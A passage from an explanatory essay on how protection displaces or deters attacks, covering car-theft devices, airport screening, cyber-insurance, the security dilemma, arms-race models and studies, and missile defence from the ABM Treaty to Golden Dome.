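The assumption of fixed resources seems the most doubtful. If widespread protection discouraged a group's backers, the group would have less to spend on every target, and one owner's guards might make the neighbours safer. Lakdawalla and Zanjani think this effect is small for global terrorist groups, whose funding probably depends more on state sponsors and old grievances than on the success rate of attacks. They give reasons for this view but no measurements. They also mention that sponsors might instead take new security measures as a sign that terrorism is working and give more.

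A subsidy to keep guards away helps only if the spending on guards is actually excessive. If guards cost each office 12 instead of 18, guarding both would bring each owner's total cost to 22, compared with 25 without guards, so the subsidy would do harm.

### Visible and hidden protection

Attackers cannot avoid protected targets if they cannot tell which ones are protected. In Lakdawalla and Zanjani's model, a group that knows only the average level of protection spreads its resources evenly, so protecting one target does not shift attacks to others. Protection can still discourage attacks in general, but owners then buy too little of it because most of the benefit goes to others.

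*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1997) tested this with Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. After a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Thieves cannot see which cars have a transmitter, so having one does not make a particular car less likely to be stolen. If Lojack reduces thefts, it does so for every car in the area.

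Lojack seems to have reduced car theft a lot. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that Ayres and Levitt found one fewer theft a year for every three Lojacks in central cities, with no appreciable change in other crimes. Theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after the device arrived, though other causes may have contributed to those raw declines. Lojack owners received less than 10% of the total benefit, and some insurers' discounts were far too small to make up the difference.

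A few transmitters can have a large effect because thieves often sell to "chop shops", which take stolen cars apart, and one transmitter is enough to lead the police to a shop. If 2% of cars carry a Lojack and a shop buys 100 stolen cars chosen without regard to it, there is an 87% chance that at least one has a transmitter. According to NBER, Lojack led to the breakup of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.

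In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had the same device. Ford installed Lojack free in certain new models in four states, and its distributors advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004 to test whether the risk to different groups of cars departed from earlier trends when the programme began. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by 22 a year, equal to about 18% of the reduction. The increase was concentrated in the nearest states, where the risk more than doubled.

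This pattern fits a market in stolen parts, where a buyer who needs parts for one Ford model cannot use those from another car. But the estimate depends on the analysis. In an earlier version of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those averted. The 2013 article, which used a different sample and statistical model, is the better guide, but such a large revision is a reason for caution about the 18% estimate.

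### From hijackings to other attacks

An attacker can also use a different method against the same enemy. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings afterwards, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. A study of hijackings alone cannot show whether the would-be hijackers switched to other methods.

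Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to model several kinds of international terrorist attack together. Their statistical model allows each kind of attack to depend on recent numbers of the others, and tests for a change when a policy begins. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Stronger defences at embassies led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run.

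In 2006, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport screening in a systematic review. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime-prevention measures, they estimated about 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions still rates screening "Promising" because its rating covers only hijackings.

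The five studies do not independently confirm the complete displacement that these figures appear to show, because four of them used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988. Anything else that made kidnappings or assassinations more common after 1973 could also look like displacement. Incident counts also do not measure harm. According to NSF, the US science funding agency, Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of protected facilities, there may have been fewer incidents but greater human harm.

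### Cyber-insurance when hackers respond

Lakdawalla and Zanjani assume that attackers have fixed resources and choose among targets. Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017), in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, instead assume that hackers decide whether to attack at all and that chance determines which firm each one attacks. One firm's security therefore benefits every firm rather than pushing hackers towards the others, because it makes hacking less profitable and so fewer people take it up.

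Suppose an attack costs a hacker 10 and a successful one brings in 100. Hackers keep joining until competition lowers each one's chance of success to 10%. If some firms then relax their security, the chance rises above 10% and more hackers join, which also endangers the firms that didn't relax theirs.

In the model, insurance lowers total spending on security and increases the number of active hackers, even when premiums match each firm's risk. American officials had hoped that insurers would improve security by charging careful firms less. But a competitive insurer has no reason to pay for precautions that mostly protect other firms. A monopoly insurer may even gain by requiring too little security, because a greater threat makes firms willing to pay more for cover. This last result depends on hackers reacting quickly. Massacci and colleagues find that plausible because a programmer can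 switch between legitimate and malicious work far more easily than a convicted burglar can change careers.

So insurance that discourages protection helps in one model and does harm in the other. Lakdawalla and Zanjani's assumptions seem to better fit a group planning a few large attacks, while those of Massacci and colleagues seem to better fit criminals who attack whichever firms they can reach. Both results are theoretical, and neither paper measures how much insurance reduces protection.

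### How much displacement researchers have measured

The measurements differ too much to give a typical figure for displacement. It was partial for visible Lojacks in Mexico and roughly complete, by number of incidents, for airport screening. Hidden Lojacks instead made unprotected cars safer.

Some studies find no displacement. After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, police guarded every Jewish institution in the city around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) used this to study car theft, because the guards were posted for reasons unrelated to it. Thefts fell where the police stood, by 75% according to Gonzalez-Navarro's summary, and did not change appreciably elsewhere. But Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the case in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* and pointed out that police had moved from unprotected blocks to protected ones. If that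 made theft easier on the unprotected blocks, comparing the two would overstate the guards' effect.

Displaced crimes are also hard to detect when they spread over many targets. In the four Mexican states with Lojack, thieves stole about 3,900 insured cars a year from models without it. If all 119 averted thefts had moved to those cars, the total would have risen by only 3%. Gonzalez-Navarro estimates that thefts of these cars fell by 8%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with complete displacement within those states, but also with a benefit to unprotected cars several times larger than the direct reduction in thefts.

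## Armament as deterrent and as provocation

When a state buys weapons, the most important reaction often comes from a single rival. Unlike a car thief, who can steal a different car if one is protected, a government that fears an armed neighbour cannot choose a different neighbour. Scholars of international politics give two opposing accounts of the rival's reaction, one in which the weapons deter the rival and one in which they provoke it.

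In the deterrence model, the rival wants something, such as territory, and weapons deter it by making an attack look too harmful to itself or unlikely to succeed. Suppose the rival would gain 100 from a successful attack and lose 60 from a failed one. With an even chance of success, attacking is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, so the rival attacks. If the other state buys enough weapons to cut the chance to 30%, attacking is worth −12 and the rival doesn't attack. The weapons directly reduce an attack's chance of success, and the rival reacts by not attacking at all, so the response factor is 0.

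In the spiral model, the rival fears its neighbour but wants nothing from it. Suppose the rival would lose 100 in a surprise attack, 60 if it struck first, and nothing in peace. It strikes first only if it thinks the chance of a surprise attack is above 60%. If the neighbour buys weapons purely for defence, and this raises the rival's estimate from 40% to 70%, the purchase causes the war that the neighbour wanted to prevent. Even if the rival does not strike, it may buy weapons too, leaving both states poorer and perhaps no safer.

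*Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) gives the standard advice to deter greedy states and warns that insecure states are a harder problem. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) calls states greedy if they would expand for reasons other than their own security, but adds that they may want security as well. The same missiles could therefore deter a greedy rival and also make it more afraid.

### The security dilemma

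The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, which Herz described in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them must each worry that the others will attack or dominate them. Each group acquires power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure and compels them to "prepare for the worst", and since no group ever feels entirely secure, they all keep accumulating power.

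*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows or avoid dark streets without troubling anyone but criminals, but states have fewer harmless options. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but notes that the British often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

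A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how easily planners miss this. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum called a British railway a "defensive advantage" and a Russian one an "offensive advantage". If both countries built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum still favoured building, because letting Russia build alone would be worse. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

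Good intentions do not remove the problem, because a government that is content today cannot bind its successors. The severity of the problem depends partly on how much a state would suffer if it trusted the wrong neighbour. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent calmly because it would have time to stop an aggressor after its aims became clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait that long. In Jervis's account, Austria, unlike Britain, therefore had to threaten or harm others to protect itself.

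### Jervis's four situations

Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. This depends partly on cost. Suppose a state can offset every 100 that its rival spends on forces by spending 60 on its own. If A spends 100, B replies with 60, A with 36, B with about 22, and so on. The replies shrink, and the exchange ends after A has spent about 156 and B about 94. If it took 120 to offset 100, the replies would keep growing, to 120, 144, 173 and so on. Jervis uses the same reasoning, without the numbers, to explain why states can probably avoid an arms race when defence is cheaper than attack and neither side demands an unreasonable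 degree of security.

If striking first gives a large advantage, each side in a crisis has reason to attack before the other does, even if both would have preferred peace. Leaders who expect short, decisive wars also recruit allies long before any crisis. They arm without waiting for clear evidence that a rival is arming, because the war might be over before their own factories could respond.

When states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can buy protection that doesn't threaten anyone, such as fortresses, which can't be used to invade. If it buys an invasion force instead, its neighbours get some warning. Combining the two conditions gives four situations.

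| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety arm, and may attack, like aggressors | The dilemma exists, but states can often be safe together |
| Offensive and defensive weapons differ | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently and get warning of others' plans | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

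Jervis thinks that most of history came closest to the top right, since attacking fortifications is usually hard but armies with mobile guns can do more than defend. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded leaders that attack had a great advantage, so they mobilised in a hurry, but trenches and machine guns then proved them wrong. Jervis argues that the same governments would have been in the doubly stable situation if they had correctly understood the weapons they already had. Leaders therefore react to what they believe about weapons, which may differ greatly from what the weapons can do. Jervis admits that his theory does not easily explain how the same powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.

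Nuclear weapons are a clearer example. A missile on land can destroy the other side's missiles on land, so more missiles for one side mean less safety for the other. A missile on a submarine can destroy a city but is a poor weapon against other submarines. If both sides keep their missiles at sea, each can build as many as it likes without giving the other a military reason to respond. By the same logic, a shield over cities counts as offensive, because its owner could attack with less fear of retaliation. Jervis acknowledged that navies also hunt submarines for ordinary reasons, such as protecting merchant ships, and that leaders may believe more missiles matter even when they make no military difference.

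### Richardson's equations

Jervis remarks that the theory of arms races by the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson fits the period before the First World War well. Richardson described the arms of two states, x and y, with a pair of equations for how fast each amount changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky means that the first state arms faster when its rival's arsenal is larger, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax means that it arms more slowly when its own arsenal is larger, because weapons are expensive and the public grows tired of paying for them. The constant g covers everything that would make the state arm even if its rival had no weapons, such as an old grievance or ambition. For the second state, l, b and h play the same roles as k, a and g.

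If y stayed fixed, x would settle where ky − ax + g = 0, at x = (ky + g)/a. Each extra unit of y therefore raises the level at which x settles by k/a units, and each extra unit of x likewise raises y by l/b units. One full round of replies multiplies an initial increase by kl/(ab). The replies die out if this number is below 1, that is, if ab is greater than kl.

A more exact derivation starts from the levels at which both equations equal zero. Let u and v be the distances of x and y from those levels. Then du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. Suppose that both distances grow at the same proportional rate r, so that du/dt = ru and dv/dt = rv. This gives (r + a)u = kv and (r + b)v = lu. Multiplying the two and cancelling uv leaves

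(r + a)(r + b) = kl, or r² + (a + b)r + (ab − kl) = 0

With positive coefficients, this equation has two real solutions, whose sum is −(a + b) and whose product is ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both solutions are negative, because their product is positive and their sum is negative, and any disturbance fades. If ab is less than kl, one solution is positive, and almost any disturbance grows.

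For two identical states with a = b = 1, g = h = 1 and k = l, the resting level is 1/(1 − k). If neither reacts to the other (k = 0), each holds 1 unit of arms. With the same grievances, each holds 2 units at k = 0.5 and 10 at k = 0.9. When k exceeds 1, arms grow without limit.

In the early years, an observer could easily mistake a race that will level off for one that won't. If both states start with nothing, after two years each has 1.8 units at k = 0.9 and 2.2 units at k = 1.1. After twenty years, each has 8.6 units at k = 0.9 and 64 at k = 1.1.

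The equations also show how little a state may gain by arming more. If k = 0.9 and one state's g doubles from 1 to 2, its arms rise from 10 to 15.3, but its rival's rise from 10 to 14.7. The state adds 5.3 units and gains a lead of about half a unit. At k = 0.5, the same change adds 1.3 units and gives a lead of two-thirds of a unit.

A rival that gives up when it sees a strong opponent would have a negative reaction coefficient. With k = 0.5 and l = −0.5, the first state settles at 1.2 units and its discouraged rival at 0.4. The equations can represent either model of the rival, but they cannot be used to determine which is right. Estimating the coefficients from real budgets is also difficult, partly because two budgets may rise together when both governments are reacting to something else, such as a new kind of ship. *Econometrics and Arms Races* (Rattinger, 1976) reviews the problems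 of estimation.

### What changes when states can choose

Richardson's equations do not model states' decisions or the use of weapons. They do not describe how a stable race could end in war or a runaway race in bankruptcy. Fearon (2011) observed in *Arming and Arms Races* that later models also had gaps. Some treated arming as a repeated game with no option to attack, and others let states attack but did not let weapons accumulate from one period to the next.

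In Fearon's simplest model, two identical states decide in each period whether to build one unit of arms. Each sees the other's choice and then decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender, so a larger m favours defence. The main danger is a "break-out", in which one state builds arms when the other does not, and immediately attacks it.

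If conquest is attractive enough relative to the cost of building, both states build until a break-out would no longer work. With equal arsenals of size n, one extra unit gives a ratio of (n + 1)/n. The attack fails if this is less than m, the ratio an attacker needs to win, so n must be greater than 1/(m − 1). The states stop at 1 unit each if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, at 2 if it needs two to one, and at 11 if it needs only 1.1 to one. As m approaches 1, the stopping point rises without limit. In this version the states never fight as long as both follow the expected course, which supports the old maxim that those who want peace should prepare for war.

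Trouble starts if one state falls behind. Suppose m = 1.5 and the arsenals are 5 and 4. If only the leader builds, the ratio rises to 6 to 4, or 1.5, and the leader can conquer its rival. If the follower were certain to build, the leader would waste money by building too. But if the leader were certain not to build, the follower could save its money by not building either, which would give the leader a reason to build. Neither can settle on a predictable choice, so each builds with some probability.

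The follower can be far more likely to build than the leader. Suppose building costs 10% of a state's income for one period, conquest raises the winner's income by 50%, and each state values the next period at 90% of the present one. Fearon's formulas imply that the follower builds about 98% of the time and the leader about once in 900 periods. War is possible but very unlikely, because the follower would lose everything if conquered and so nearly always catches up.

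Fearon also lets the chance of victory rise gradually with the balance of arms instead of jumping at a threshold. The states may then fight at the very start, because both foresee that building enough arms to be safe would cost more than avoiding war is worth. Such a war is more likely when attack has the advantage, which raises the level of arms needed for safety, and when the states are greedier.

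Fearon then matches a greedy state with one that wants only security. The security seeker arms to deter, while the greedy state has no reason to pay for an army it will never get to use. On average, the security seeker therefore arms more, and an observer who took the larger arsenal as a sign of aggression would suspect the wrong state. The contest can end peacefully, with only the security seeker armed or with both armed to a stable level, but it can also end with the greedy state ahead and able to attack or extort. Fearon's results suggest that war is not very likely.

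States can harm each other by arming even when each knows what the other wants, which removes the fear behind the spiral model. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon models this for states whose arms also affect how they settle other disputes. He finds a feedback loop in which arming to deter makes the existing peace less valuable to the state that pays for the arms. Suppose a government can enjoy 100 a year in peace and expects the equivalent of 85 a year from fighting. If deterrence costs 20 a year, peace is worth only 80, so fighting looks better, provided victory would end the need for those arms. The other state then has to arm more heavily to make fighting unattractive again, which makes peace less valuable to that state as well.

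### Whether arms races precede war

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tested whether serious disputes were more likely to end in war when they followed an arms race. For each of 99 disputes, he multiplied the smoothed rates at which the two sides had been increasing their military strength. A high product was meant to identify a race in which both sides were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 others.

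Critics soon attacked Wallace's method. His index multiplied two states' growth rates, so a pair growing at 25% and 4% a year scored the same as a pair both growing at 10%, and one-sided build-ups could count as races. Wallace had also split the world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of states. A war of three countries against three others contains nine such pairs, and counting each pair separately treats one war as nine pieces of evidence.

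Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised Wallace's coding and index and tried to replicate the result with disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970, but did not find the strong link. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, ran the test with several measures of arms races and several sets of disputes, and found a positive and statistically significant link whichever measure and set she used. The counts below for Sample come from one of these combinations, which applies Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes.

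| | War after an arms race | War without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's result conflicts with Sample's less than it seems to. He had only 13 disputes with an arms race, so counting one or two wars differently would change his result. If each dispute is treated as independent, his counts are consistent with war being about 0.6 to 6 times as likely after an arms race as without one. The range for Sample's counts is about 1.7 to 6. Wallace's twentyfold difference is far above both ranges.

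Sample also removed the disputed pairs from the world wars, which did not change the findings much. She noticed that whether an arms race counts as escalating to war depends on how long one waits. Many of the races that both Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending without escalation were followed within five years by war between the same countries.

Serious disputes seem to end in war more often when both sides have been arming. Most disputes that follow an arms race do not end in war, at least in Diehl's and Sample's data. None of the three sets of counts is evidence that arming makes a dispute less likely to escalate.

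### States that arm because they expect war

These figures are harder to interpret because governments arm when they feel threatened. *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett, 2012) studies military spending in many countries as a response to external threats. If such threats drive spending, they can produce both the arms race and the war, even if the arms do nothing to cause the war.

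Suppose there are 250 disputes, 50 between bitter enemies and 200 between milder opponents. Enemies go to war in 30% of their disputes and milder opponents in 5%, regardless of what weapons they have bought. But 40 of the 50 enemy pairs have been in an arms race, compared with 10 of the 200 milder pairs. The 50 racing pairs then have an average of 12.5 wars, a rate of 25%. The other 200 pairs also average 12.5 wars, a rate of about 6%. These rates are close to those in Sample's table, even though arms races have no effect on war in this example.

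Researchers could solve the problem by comparing equally hostile pairs of states, but no one can measure hostility. Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, argued that mutual build-ups have a real effect because leaders steeped in the idea that strength keeps the peace see disputes differently, and make different choices in them, when both sides are arming. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to her 1997 article that researchers needed a better theory of the connection between arms races and war, and tests that could show whether it was direct, indirect or spurious. Later researchers used long-standing rivalry between two states as a stand-in for their motives. Nioutsikos nevertheless describes the debate as stalemated, and proposes to identify periods of mutual build-up first and then search the historical record for evidence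 of what motivated them.

The counts include only disputes, so they also leave out cases where weapons deterred a rival from starting one. Imagine 100 pairs of states that, without arms races, would have 40 disputes. If 8% of those led to war, there would be 3.2 wars. Now suppose that arms races would prevent all but the 10 most serious disputes, and that 26% of those would lead to war. There would then be 2.6 wars, so arms races would reduce the number of wars even though the remaining disputes were about three times as likely to escalate. No one knows whether the real numbers look like this, but counts of disputes alone cannot rule it out.

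### Objections to the spiral model

Even theorists sympathetic to the spiral model have found gaps in it. In his 1976 book, Jervis wrote that states seeking the ability to defend themselves end up with too little security because others respond by arming. Glaser points out that this explains why a state is less secure than it was just after buying arms, but not why it is less secure than it was before buying them. The rival's response may cancel most of the benefit and still leave the state slightly safer than before. For the state to end up in more danger, something else has to happen, such as both sides acquiring weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

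Glaser also doubts that rational states would become more hostile merely because they cannot read each other's motives. If a greedy state and a frightened one are equally likely to buy a weapon, buying it is no evidence of which kind the buyer is. Uncertainty alone does not justify assuming the worst, as Jervis had suggested states tend to do, and a state that always did so would adopt policies that were too provocative. Spirals of hostility therefore need either arms purchases that are evidence of the buyer's motives or leaders who misread the purchases.

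Other critics doubt that the balance between attack and defence explains much. Glaser cites a 1995 conference paper in which Fearon argued that the frequency of war in broad historical periods contradicts the theory's predictions. A defender of the theory could reply that leaders act on what they believe about the balance, as they did in 1914, and that greed and relative power matter too. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a historian who knows how a war started may be tempted to infer the leaders' beliefs from their actions.

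The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is also unclear in practice. Glaser, following Jervis, lists reasons why a state that wants only security might still buy offensive weapons. It may have distant allies to protect, need to retake land lost at the start of a war, or want to deter an attack by threatening a counter-attack.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes further and argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If so, Jervis's more hopeful situations are of little practical use to them. But a constant condition cannot by itself explain why arms races are much more intense in some decades than in others, which the balance between attack and defence was supposed to explain.

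Even if the balance matters, a shift towards attack need not make states worse off. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to keep the peace. It falls as attack becomes easier but eventually rises again, even though war is likely when attack has a large advantage. Welfare is presumably lowest where peace is still possible but requires a very expensive arsenal. Fearon's first model gives a similar result over part of the range, since the stable arsenal grows rapidly as m approaches 1.

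Randall Schweller's more basic objection was that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists, because its neighbours have a real aggressor to fear. Glaser disagrees, arguing that a state that wants only security may see value in seizing territory if this would strengthen it against a greedy neighbour. Other countries could then reasonably fear the first state too, even though it would have left everyone alone in a safer world.

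Jervis came to doubt that the Cold War, the most prominent example of a security dilemma, had been one. He raised the question in an article in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*. Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls reading it three or four times before realising, to his astonishment, that Jervis was arguing that the dilemma had not caused the Cold War. When they met, Gavin asked him what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not, and whether he believed such a thing existed. Jervis answered with questions of his own.

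Pure cases of the spiral model, in which two states that want only security arm out of mutual fear, may be rare if the longest nuclear arms race did not begin that way. But what each side buys for its own protection can still worsen a rivalry that has other causes. Jervis's argument for keeping missiles on submarines depends on what those missiles can hit, so it holds however the Cold War began.

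## Defences that also make attack easier

A missile shield cannot destroy a city, but a simple example shows why Jervis counted a shield over cities as an offensive weapon.

Suppose country B has 1,000 nuclear warheads and country A builds a shield that can stop 80 of them. If B strikes first, 920 warheads arrive, and A is ruined much as it would have been without the shield. If A strikes first and destroys 90% of B's warheads before B can launch them, B has 100 left, and only 20 arrive. The shield therefore reduces the number of warheads reaching A by 8% if B strikes first and by 80% if A does.

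The 100 surviving warheads are B's second-strike force, the nuclear weapons it could still use after an enemy's first strike. B relies on them to deter A. Even if A bought the shield only for protection, B's planners have to consider whether some future government of A would risk a war in which it expected to be hit by 20 warheads instead of 100. The outcome for A depends on how B's planners respond.

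| | Warheads reaching A if B strikes first | Warheads reaching A if A strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1,000 | 100 |
| Shield, no response from B | 920 | 20 |
| Shield, B doubles its arsenal | 1,920 | 120 |
| Shield, B protects its warheads so that 18% survive | 920 | 100 |
| Shield that stops nothing, B doubles its arsenal | 2,000 | 200 |

If B doubles its arsenal, A is worse off than it was with no shield, whoever strikes first. B could instead move some missiles to submarines or trucks, so that 18% of its warheads survive an attack instead of 10%. This restores the original threat of retaliation without strengthening B's first strike, so it is the response A should hope for. To restore that threat by building more of its existing missiles, B would need 1,800 warheads in total, which means adding ten for each one the shield can stop.

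The shield also makes a crisis more dangerous. Without it, B can land ten times as many warheads by striking first as by waiting for A to strike. The shield raises that ratio to 46, which gives B more reason to launch if it thinks an attack is coming, even if the warning is false.

The example assumes that the shield stops a fixed number of warheads. If it stopped 8% of whatever arrived, it would help A equally in both cases. Real shields have a limited stock of interceptors, so they are closer to the example, though decoys and failed interceptors complicate the comparison. It is also optimistic to assume that A could destroy 90% of B's arsenal, particularly if B has submarines at sea. And 20 warheads would still kill millions of people, so a sane government of A would still have strong reason not to attack. The concern is greatest for a country with a small arsenal, because a modest shield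 might stop most of the warheads that survive.

### The 1960s debate and the ABM Treaty

Economists were already studying this problem in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both designing missile defences. McGuire's *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense* (1967) compared the damage each side would suffer under different combinations of weapons. If missiles carry one warhead each and sit in dispersed, hardened silos, an attacker has to use more than one missile to destroy one of the enemy's, so attacking is a poor way to disarm the enemy. Accurate missiles with several warheads reverse this. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five missiles.

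When McGuire added effective missile defences to such weapons, the side that struck first gained an advantage and both sides suffered less damage, so both had less reason to avoid war. He also warned that the words "offensive" and "defensive" are misleading, because a missile aimed at enemy silos may limit damage at home, while a shield over one's own silos preserves the ability to inflict it. In his analysis, better defensive technology mostly removes the most destructive outcomes, while larger budgets on both sides mostly remove the least destructive ones, so he did not conclude that defences were simply bad.

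Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, judged that neither superpower could then disarm the other, and considered whether mutual defence could replace mutual deterrence. Soviet leaders found the idea attractive. *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked whether relying on offensive or defensive systems was more conducive to peace. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought a large shield would only lead the other side to build more missiles, but that September he announced a small one to defend against China.

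The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the superpowers' missile defences for thirty years. It allowed them two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months.

Even the small system around Moscow prompted a reaction. Britain, which had far fewer missiles than the Americans, spent about £1 billion on a programme called Chevaline to get its submarine-launched warheads past the Moscow interceptors. The American reaction is harder to interpret. Planners had justified missiles with several warheads partly as a way through Soviet defences, and the United States began deploying them in 1970. But it kept adding them after the treaty had limited those defences to almost nothing. Perhaps the programme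 had too much momentum to stop, or perhaps the military had always wanted the extra warheads to cover more targets.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the end of the treaty

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, included plans for weapons in space. In 1985 his adviser Paul Nitze said the system should be deployed only if each addition to it cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome that addition. Otherwise the Soviet Union could restore its threat for less than the United States had spent reducing it.

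The United States never built the shield, but the programme disrupted arms control, at least for a while. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed when Gorbachev insisted that research on the shield stay in the laboratory. The two leaders still signed a treaty the following year abolishing a whole class of missiles.

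President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, citing the danger from terrorists and small hostile states. President Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

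The best-known response came much later, in 2018, when Putin presented a set of new delivery systems. Lamb and Grego (2026) report in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that he announced them as a direct response to the American withdrawal. They add that the withdrawal gave both Russia and China a powerful incentive to develop weapons that could get past missile defences.

Putin's explanation is evidence, but he gave it less than three weeks before an election and had a strong incentive to blame Washington. Russia's stock of deployed long-range warheads also fell after 2002, under later arms control agreements. If the American withdrawal changed Russian policy, it probably affected the kinds of weapons Russia built more than the total number.

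### Golden Dome

A 1999 American law had limited national missile defence to small attacks, such as one by North Korea. The United States relied on deterrence against Russia and China. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, even a moderate attack would overwhelm the country's 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome. Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* quotes the order's aim of defending the country against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", including attacks by "peer" adversaries. Officials have since described a more modest start. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who is in charge, said in September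 2026 that the priority was defending against a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack is a surprise attack on a country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against these attacks, and the second, due by 2035, would add new technology.

The cost depends heavily on which system one means. Trump first put it at $175 billion, and Guetlein now puts it at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system roughly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit account for about 70% of the cost of acquiring that system. The office warned that even this system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Guetlein replied that the office was not estimating what he was building, but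 the Pentagon had refused to brief the office's analysts.

Orbiting interceptors are an expensive defence because most of the fleet is always out of range. The interceptors keep moving, and one must already be close by to hit a missile during the roughly three to five minutes that its engines burn. Lamb and Grego (2025), in *Golden Dome*, cite an American Physical Society study that they helped to lead. It found that stopping four liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles launched together would take at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors, even on favourable assumptions. Stopping ten faster-burning solid-fuelled missiles would take about 40,000 and cost around $1 trillion to build and launch. That is about $100 billion for each missile stopped, which is very far from meeting Nitze's condition. Kimball (2025), in *Golden Dome*, argues more generally that a determined nuclear power can add missiles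 faster and more cheaply than its opponent can add defences.

### The case for a limited shield

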